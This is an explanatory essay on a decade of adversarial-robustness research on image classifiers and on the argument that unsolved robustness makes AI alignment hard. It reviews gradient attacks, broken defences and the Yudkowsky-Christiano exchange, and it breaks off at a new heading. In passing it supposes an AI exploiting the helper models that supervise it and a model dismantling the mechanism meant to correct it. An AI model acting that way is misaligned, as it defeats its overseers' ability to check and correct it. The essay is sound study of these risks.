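# What unsolved adversarial robustness was taken to imply about the difficulty of AI alignment

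## What an adversarial example is and what robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it err. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "panda". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. These networks label new photographs very accurately, yet a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, and other researchers have broken most of them.

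AI alignment is a separate field, concerned with whether an AI system tries to do what its designers or users intend. Between 2017 and 2023, several people in that field argued that if years of work could not protect a classifier against slightly altered pixels, it must be very hard to guarantee how far more capable systems will behave. Others answered that altered pixels are a misleading model of alignment, or that alignment does not need such guarantees. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what the robustness researchers were trying to achieve.

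### The discovery

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and ran a numerical search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for networks trained on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and for two large photograph classifiers, AlexNet and QuocNet. One figure pairs a range of ordinary photographs with nearly identical altered copies, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

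Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than deliberate alterations do. On the digits, altered images with an average distortion of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise of size 1.0, about sixteen times larger, left it at 51%. Many images altered to fool one network also fooled others with a different design or different training images, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failures occur in "pockets" of the space of possible images, which are so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, even though nearly every ordinary picture is close to one.

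Many authors have since made the small change part of the definition. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the term only for a correctly classified image that a network misclassifies after a slight perturbation, and gives the example of a panda that becomes a "wombat". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, preferred a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker need not start from an existing image or keep the change small. The broader definition is better suited to a comparison with alignment, since few of the inputs that worry alignment researchers are slightly altered images.

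### Turning the training gradient on the image

Training uses a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the network's output is far from the correct label and a low one when it is close. Calculus gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, and these rates together are called the gradient. Training nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many thousands of times.

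An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input by holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to make each one slightly lighter or darker to raise the loss (see the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, 2024). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

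How small is small? A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so it is a list of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A norm turns a list of changes into a single size, and researchers mostly use two:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
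- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. An L2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one value, or of about 8 steps in each of a thousand.

The two norms measure changes differently. Moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 has an L∞ size of only 0.03 but an L2 size of about 12. Two unrelated photographs from ImageNet, the standard large image collection, are typically about 130 apart in L2. A change that stays under such a limit is called an Lp-bounded perturbation, where p stands for the choice of norm.

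### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effect needs no exotic explanation, because even a linear model shows it. Such a model multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and the attacker can change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

To push the output up, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change adds 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, to the output, so with n values and weights of magnitude m the total shift is ε × m × n, about 47. If the attacker instead chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, about 0.12. The two perturbations are the same size in either norm, but their effects differ by a factor of √n, here 388,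 which grows with the number of pixels. If the signs of the weights bore no relation to the picture, the model's output on an unaltered image would typically be no larger than about 4, so a shift of 47 would determine the model's answer, while a shift of 0.12 would rarely change it.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. They also tried to protect a deeper network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits without protection. Training it on digits with random noise of the same maximum size lowered that error rate only to 86.2%, while training it on digits altered by the attack lowered it to 17.9%. The second method is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails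 and the trainer adds them to the training data.

The linear account is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the path from an image to its altered copy, and found that the path crosses many regions with different linear behaviour. Under the linear account, there would be only one. The arithmetic still explains how negligible changes to each pixel can add up to a large change, and why random testing would miss it.

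### Threat models and robust accuracy

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a wombat. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error at all or one particular wrong label. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker has the full model, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box tests became the most common kind because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. Capabilities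 are usually defined by an Lp limit on changes to the input. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and other embodied systems, still treats success rates as meaningful only under a stated threat model and warns against comparing them across different ones.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the Lp threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real attacks. They justify using it on the grounds that a defence that fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, even though success against the perturbations does not imply success against those attackers. Much of the later argument about alignment depends on how broadly this asymmetry holds.

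Once the threat model is fixed, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an adversary alters each one within the limit. The measured figure depends heavily on the attack used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to resist L∞ changes of 8 brightness steps. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 56.1% against the one-step attack. An iterated attack, which takes many small gradient steps and trims any change that exceeds the limit, lowered the same network's accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

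### The objective of robust training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that aim with another, which became the standard statement of the problem:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, for example every change with an L∞ size of at most ε, and δ is one such change. L is the loss, so the part in square brackets is the highest loss an allowed change can cause on that image. E is the average of this quantity over images from the natural data distribution, and the trainer chooses θ to minimise it. The formula combines attack (the inner maximisation) and defence (the outer minimisation) in one problem. Adversarial training alternates between the two, first finding a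 damaging δ for each image and then adjusting θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

If the trainer could drive this quantity to zero, no allowed attack would succeed. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers use the best δ that an iterated attack finds, and a more damaging one may exist. The formula also takes the worst case only in a small neighbourhood of each image and then averages over natural images, so even a value of zero would not show how the network behaves on inputs far from all of them.

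Certified robustness deals with the missed δ. It is a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the model's answer on a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such proofs for large networks by adding random noise to an image many times over, classifying every noisy copy and returning the most frequent answer. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small shift of the original image cannot overturn the vote. For noise of strength σ, a winning label with probability p and a runner-up with probability q, the answer provably holds for every change with an L2 size below

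R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 0.64. (In practice p and q are estimates from samples, so the certificate carries a small, chosen probability of error.) On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 limit of 0.5, and later in the same year *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised it to 56%. A certified figure is a lower bound that no future attack can reduce. It covers a very small region, though, when unrelated photographs lie 130 apart.

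### Average-case performance and worst-case guarantees

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs. Testers can estimate it by drawing a thousand inputs and counting the errors. A worst-case guarantee means that the system never fails beyond a stated severity on any input it could meet, and sampling cannot establish that. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they almost certainly can't tell this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure has a much better chance of finding it. If a strong adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is good evidence of safety, but not proof.

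Whether alignment needs the stronger standard depends partly on what alignment means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives, not competence. An assistant who buys apples for someone, not realizing they prefer oranges, is still aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stereotypical example of misalignment, a system that wants the long-run future to contain many paperclips when people want human flourishing. By this definition, misreading a photograph is not in itself a failure of alignment, so drawing conclusions about alignment from adversarial robustness requires further premises.

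One of them concerns stakes. Occasional failures are acceptable in most software because someone can notice them and repair the damage. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, consider future settings "where a single failure could be catastrophic". In such a setting, a system that makes a million decisions a day and fails on one in a billion will still fail about once every three years, and if that failure is irreversible, the low failure rate does not make up for it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the corresponding worry about advanced AI, that a system could perform well throughout training yet still behave unacceptably on some input once in use.

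### The inference from robustness to alignment

Different writers have emphasised different parts of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, emphasised the boundaries that gradient-based training produces. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI focused on helper models, which developers use to train, supervise or check another model. It argued that many alignment proposals fail if the main system can exploit its helpers. The full argument, including the unstated steps, is as follows.

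1. Researchers have worked since 2013 to make image classifiers robust to small deliberate changes, and they have not succeeded.
2. The cause is general. It lies in how systems learn from examples, not in anything peculiar to images or small changes, so other learned systems also have inputs on which they fail badly despite good average performance.
3. More data, larger models and greater skill will not remove such inputs before AI systems become able to cause irreversible harm.
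4. Some of these inputs will come up in use, because attackers, the variety of the world, or AI systems trained against a helper model will find them.
5. Aligning a system that can cause irreversible harm therefore requires a worst-case guarantee, either for the system itself or for the helper models behind it.
6. A guarantee against catastrophic failures alone is not much easier to get than robustness in general.

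Conclusion: aligning such a system with present methods of machine learning is very hard, and may be impossible until someone solves robustness.

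## How defences for image classifiers kept failing

The argument starts with a historical claim, and most of the evidence for it comes from three studies, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, in which researchers launched new attacks on defences that others had reported as effective. They got past 30 of the 32 defences, at least in part. These failures support a pessimistic view of learned systems in general if no defence could have worked, but they mostly show that testing is hard if the cause was poor testing by the designers.

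### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to label altered images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack designed without regard to the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than people had believed. One of the six caught 99% of images altered by simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary photographs.

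In the next test, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Such an attacker writes a single loss function that is low only when the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it, then follows its gradient as before. Five of the detectors now added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One defence retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh class for altered digits. It caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than the uninformed attacker's.

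Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst, unsurprisingly, since a second network has adversarial examples of its own. Other detectors relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered images that turned out to be peculiar to the dataset. Handwritten digits in the MNIST collection sit in the middle of the picture, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero, and typical attacks changed those pixels too. The difference vanished on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One group blurred each image before classifying it, but blurring only adds another layer to the network, and an attack that included this layer needed no larger changes than before.

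The most effective of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network, repeated the classification and checked whether the label stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, because it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then searched for changes that would fool many versions of the network at once, each with different parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these changes had to be about five times larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network, but they were still too small for a person to see. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

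### Obfuscated gradients

As iterated gradient attacks became the standard test, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which means they left the adversarial examples in place but spoiled the gradient that attackers use to find them.

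One of the seven passes each image through a filter before classifying it. In its simplest version the filter rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, and the effect on an attack is easy to follow:

1. An iterated attack calculates how the loss would change if a pixel became very slightly lighter.
2. After rounding, the pixel almost always has the same value as before, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero.
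3. With no direction to follow, the attack leaves the image roughly as it was. The classifier labels it correctly, and the designer counts this as an attack that the defence withstood.
4. The classifier behind the filter is no better than it was. Some permitted change still pushes enough pixels across a rounding threshold to fool it.
5. An attacker who knows about the filter runs the image through it as usual, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, yet over many steps the attack finds the damaging change.

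The strongest filter in this family had kept accuracy on ImageNet above 60% under its designers' attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%.

Randomness can spoil a gradient too. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was of little use for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Other defences put each input through a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model (a network that has learned which images are probable) to replace each input with a more probable one nearby. The attackers avoided the chain by approximating it with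 something simpler.

A robust accuracy of 80% can therefore mean two very different things. Perhaps four images in five have no adversarial example within the limit, or perhaps the examples exist and the attack did not find them. The figure alone cannot tell the two apart, but other results sometimes can. An attacker with full access to a model can do anything that an attacker without access can do, so the first should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues noticed that one defence, thermometer encoding, violated this rule in its own published results. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against images that someone had altered to fool a different network. The white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning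 signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks around each defence and broke six of the seven completely. The seventh, which also used a generative model, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences at the conference that did not obfuscate gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative. They could not push the robustness of either below what had been claimed for it.

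### Thirteen defences with better tests

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. In 2017 almost no designers tested new defences this way, and in 2018 about a third did. By 2020 nearly all of them did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the newer defences they chose from recent leading conferences, which suggests that poor testing was not the whole problem.

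The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. However, the study reported the outcome for every defence selected, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the attacks. Their confirmation matters because Nicholas Carlini took part in all three studies and a small group of people did much of the attacking.

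The new attacks used existing techniques, and most were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function that was a poor measure of whether the attack was succeeding. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and picked the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right, but they reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37% by targeting one wrong class at a time and raising its score relative to the others.

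Another defence tried to detect altered images by their unusual response to random noise. Standard attacks are easy to detect this way because they tend either to stop just past the point where the label changes, where a little noise changes it back, or to continue until the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until the network's scores for it resembled those for an ordinary image of another class. The detector had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none of theirs once they also accounted for the noise.

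The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020, all for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of about 8 brightness steps.

| Defence | How it works | Reported robust accuracy | After an adaptive attack | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
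| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Four of the five defences include some form of adversarial training, and all four were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added component weakened the attack used during training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. An addition could therefore make a working method less robust while raising its measured score.

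Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They argued that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Testing a defence against every known attack is a useful check, but the main test should be an attack designed for that defence.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardised

Testing defences by hand is slow, and two experts may get different results. In the same year, Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) offered a common minimum test. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that fail in different ways and has no settings to tune, so a designer cannot weaken the test by accident. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are iterated gradient attacks with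 different loss functions and automatic step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradient, so obfuscated gradients do not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran their attack package, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from recent papers. All but one turned out less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. *RobustBench* (2020) then introduced a public leaderboard that also fixed the image dataset, the norm used to measure changes to an image, and the limit on their size. The leaderboard excludes types of defence that mainly obstruct gradient attacks, and its makers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

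AutoAttack does not replace attacks designed by hand. It had been tried on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to detectors. A good AutoAttack score is fairly strong evidence that a plain, adversarially trained network is robust, because nothing in such a network interferes with the attack. The same score is much weaker evidence for an unusual design, as a prominent case from 2024 showed.

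### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan, both then at Google DeepMind, proposed the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It had two main parts. The first imitated the small movements of the human eye by giving the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. The second combined predictions from many of the network's intermediate layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when a network misclassifies an altered photograph of a dog as a car, its earlier layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. To limit the effect of a single layer that was badly wrong, they adjusted the scores and gave each class, for example, its third-highest score across the layers instead of its average.

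They reported that, without adversarial training, the defence had robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. When an attacker optimised an image against the defence, the changes often looked like the target class to a person, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. Earlier robust models had behaved the same way, so this seemed to be evidence that the robustness was real.

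In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and another colleague reported that they had cut the accuracy to nearly zero. This time the attackers had made the mistake of measuring the limit of 8 brightness steps in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented that the changes could therefore grow to 160 steps over the attack's maximum of 20 rounds. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error.

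A corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), added three researchers, two of whom had designed AutoAttack. The team trained the defence with its public code and confirmed that it scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, then strengthened the attack in stages. A gradient attack with more steps reduced accuracy to 54%. The largest drop, to 33%, came from attacking a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of the voting rule, then using the altered images on the real defence. This showed that the voting rule had been obscuring the gradient. Averaging over the defence's randomness reduced accuracy to 28%, and using more steps and a different loss function reduced it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

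Fort accepted that the defence was weaker than first reported but not that it was worthless. Using a larger version with all 54 layers of the network, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 against properly limited attacks, still less than half of the original claim. He also showed a lecture audience two images on which the attack had succeeded and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, which suggests that some of the "failures" are due as much to the metric as to the model. However, he showed only two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own altered images looked like the target class. Their accuracy figures come from just 100 test images, but the uncertainty is a few percentage points and the drop was more than 30.

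As in 2018, randomness and an awkward component hid adversarial examples from a standard test. Zhang and colleagues needed only existing techniques to find them. The episode shows that a report of a broken defence needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and using a separate program to check them against the original defence and data.

### What held up

Adversarial training held up much better. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of other defences by tens of points, but they measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, close to its original 45.8%. That network scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Later researchers kept the basic method and raised accuracy under attack, partly by using larger networks and more training images. According to RobustBench, a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues reached 59.5%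 under AutoAttack and 89.7% on unaltered images. A 2023 model by Wang and colleagues reached 70.7%, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

The most recent survey, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), covers 186 adversarially trained models. Its highest accuracy under AutoAttack, taken from the RobustBench leaderboard, is 75.3%. Amini and colleagues built the model that achieved this in 2024 by adding an operation to a network after training, and it scored 93.6% on unaltered images. The 75.3% may be somewhat too high, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place on the same leaderboard to a different model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack alone, and an adaptive attack on the added operation could explain the difference.

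For ImageNet, the usual L∞ limit is 4 brightness steps, rather than 8. The best ImageNet model on the list scores 62.1% under attack and 78.8% on unaltered images, and the 30 listed models average 46.7% under attack. Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, where the best model scores 44.8% under attack.

Robust models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points more than the most robust models. The gap has narrowed over time, as robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. But Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. That could mean that the method has stopped improving, or only that fewer people now submit models.

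Certified robustness has also improved. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their 2018 study because those defences came with proofs, and in 2019 randomized smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. That radius is small compared with the ImageNet leaderboard's limit, which is an L∞ change of four brightness steps. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by the same amount produces a change about 388 times larger in L2 than in L∞, so the proof covers every L∞ change only up to 0.5/388, or about a third of a brightness step.

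Covering four steps this way would require a radius of about 6.1. If the winning label took 99.9% of the vote and the runner-up took the remaining 0.1%, the formula for the radius would require noise of strength 2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that strong would leave very little of the photograph intact. The certified and measured figures therefore estimate different things, and most of the robustness that adversarial training appears to provide at the larger limit is unproven.

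Zhang and colleagues name adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as the approaches that have lasted. They write that other defences supported only by tests "all end up broken without exception". This slightly overstates the record, since a few kept some robustness. "A decade of failure" fairly describes the attempts to get robustness easily, by detecting altered images, filtering them or adding randomness, but not adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 46% to about 75% in seven years. The best of these models still misclassify about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, and a worst-case guarantee would have to cover far more than such small changes.

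## The view that gradient descent learns the wrong boundary

In a 2018 comment on Alex Zhu's FAQ about Paul Christiano's research plan, Yudkowsky argued that the failures of image classifiers resulted from how training works in general. In his view, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, had learned a slightly wrong boundary around "panda". He expected it to do the same for anything else people teach by example, including the behaviour they want from a powerful AI.

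Christiano hoped to build powerful AI in stages. People would train a modest assistant, copies of it would help them supervise the training of a more capable one, and the cycle would repeat. Each assistant was meant to be "corrigible", which roughly means that it helps its operators, lets them correct it and does not manipulate them. Yudkowsky doubted that training on human-labelled data would produce a function close enough to the one people meant. He also doubted that a capable mind could easily learn deference, but his reasons for that did not include adversarial examples.

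### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky predicted that learned functions would keep the kind of "weird squiggles" that adversarial examples expose.

1. Labels do not settle which function a network learns. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training photographs, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. Countless functions agree on the photographs and disagree elsewhere, and gradient descent may arrive at one that nobody meant.
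2. Some of the resulting errors lie among inputs that look typical. A person who glanced at such an input would see nothing odd, and a test set would almost never include one.
3. Strong optimisation finds them. Suppose a learned measure of how good a plan is errs on one plan in a billion and gives those plans its highest scores. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never meet an error, but a search through ten billion plans will turn up about ten and choose one of them.
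4. More computing power, in any amount that people could really obtain, will not remove the errors.
5. In a staged plan the errors spread, because an assistant with squiggles helps to train its successor.

A network can pass millions of random tests even if its boundary is wrong in certain directions, because random inputs almost never lie in those directions. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an example from *Adversarial Spheres*, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues built a case simple enough to check. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. The network's design made its boundary an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one,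 whereas a correct boundary lies between the two in every direction.

A numerical example shows how this can happen. Such a network labels a point (x₁, …, xₙ) "inner" if c₁x₁² + … + cₙxₙ² is less than 1, where the c's are learned numbers. An axis is correct if its c lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. Suppose half of the c's are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that every axis is wrong. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the sum is close to the average c, 0.8, times the squared radius. This is 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so both labels are right. In 500 dimensions, a random point would get the wrong label less than once in a trillion draws. But an adversary can pick a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with a c of 1.2. The sum is then 1.2, so the network labels the point "outer".

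So any feasible amount of random testing can miss errors, as the argument requires. The claim about computing power is a forecast, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of how much would be enough. He did not expect Ian Goodfellow, who devised the fast gradient sign method, to produce a competitive training method without squiggles before anyone tried to build general AI from machine learning. He wished Goodfellow well, and would have recommended giving him a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

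Yudkowsky also cited the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow also invented. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Yudkowsky wrote that if training were as tractable as Christiano's plan needed, GANs would have more or less worked at the first attempt and become very stable within six months. Christiano pointed out that, by Goodfellow's own account, GANs had worked on the night he thought of them. They did remain unstable, though Christiano thought anyone could have predicted this on paper. The episode is weak evidence for either side.

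### Christiano's reply

A model can do badly on inputs unlike its training data, Christiano replied, but its developers can then train it on those inputs and repeat the process. If an AI's own searches produce strange inputs, those are the inputs to train on. He thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks satisfying what learning theorists call an online regret bound. Regret is the total loss a model incurs over a sequence of T tasks, while it continues to learn, minus the total loss of the best fixed model in some comparison class:

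regret(T) = Σₜ Lₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ Lₜ(θ)

Here θₜ is the model's parameters at task t, and Lₜ is the loss on that task. Suppose each mistake adds one to the loss and regret never exceeds √T. The model then makes at most 100 more mistakes than the best fixed model over 10,000 tasks, or 1% of tasks, and at most 1,000 more over a million, or 0.1%. The bound holds even if the tasks keep changing, as long as training continues.

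However, it limits only how many mistakes a model makes, not how bad each one is. Christiano acknowledged this, telling another commenter that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until its developers supplied corrective data, which they generally cannot do after a catastrophe. He considered a small number of catastrophic errors the harder problem, and gave the example of a model that fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it.

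But he did not think this problem had much to do with squiggles. To avoid catastrophe, a model needs some "easy" property on every input, such as never choosing actions that are well optimised to break the training process, and does not need to trace an intricate boundary exactly. A great many models might have that property. Developers could leave a very wide margin around anything irreversible. This would work only if the margin did not make the intended task much harder, and if trainers could tell a model that always keeps the margin from one that would someday cross it.

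Another commenter objected that an AI with a task as large as preventing nuclear war cannot treat catastrophe as a separate, bounded problem, because many small decisions may go wrong together. Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that nobody can completely separate out the risk of catastrophe. He aimed to prevent the particular class of failures he regarded as alignment failures.

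He predicted that the smallest network that classifies every perturbed version of natural images correctly is probably larger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and that it needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The two forecasts conflict less directly than this suggests. Christiano's forecast concerned perturbations of natural images and set no limit on model capacity or data. Yudkowsky's covered any squiggle that a powerful intelligence could find, allowed only obtainable amounts of computing power, and required the robust method to compete with ordinary training. If robust image classification were possible but took a thousand times the resources of ordinary training, they could both be right. Their main disagreement is over how many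 resources robustness requires and whether anyone can supply them before dangerous systems exist. Later experiments with larger models and datasets bear on how many are required.

Christiano compared alignment to encryption. Writing a good encryption library takes a lot of work, but once it is sound, users can keep ahead of faster computers by lengthening the keys. He put the chance that alignment scales this way at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it at less than one in ten.

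### Real features that nobody intended

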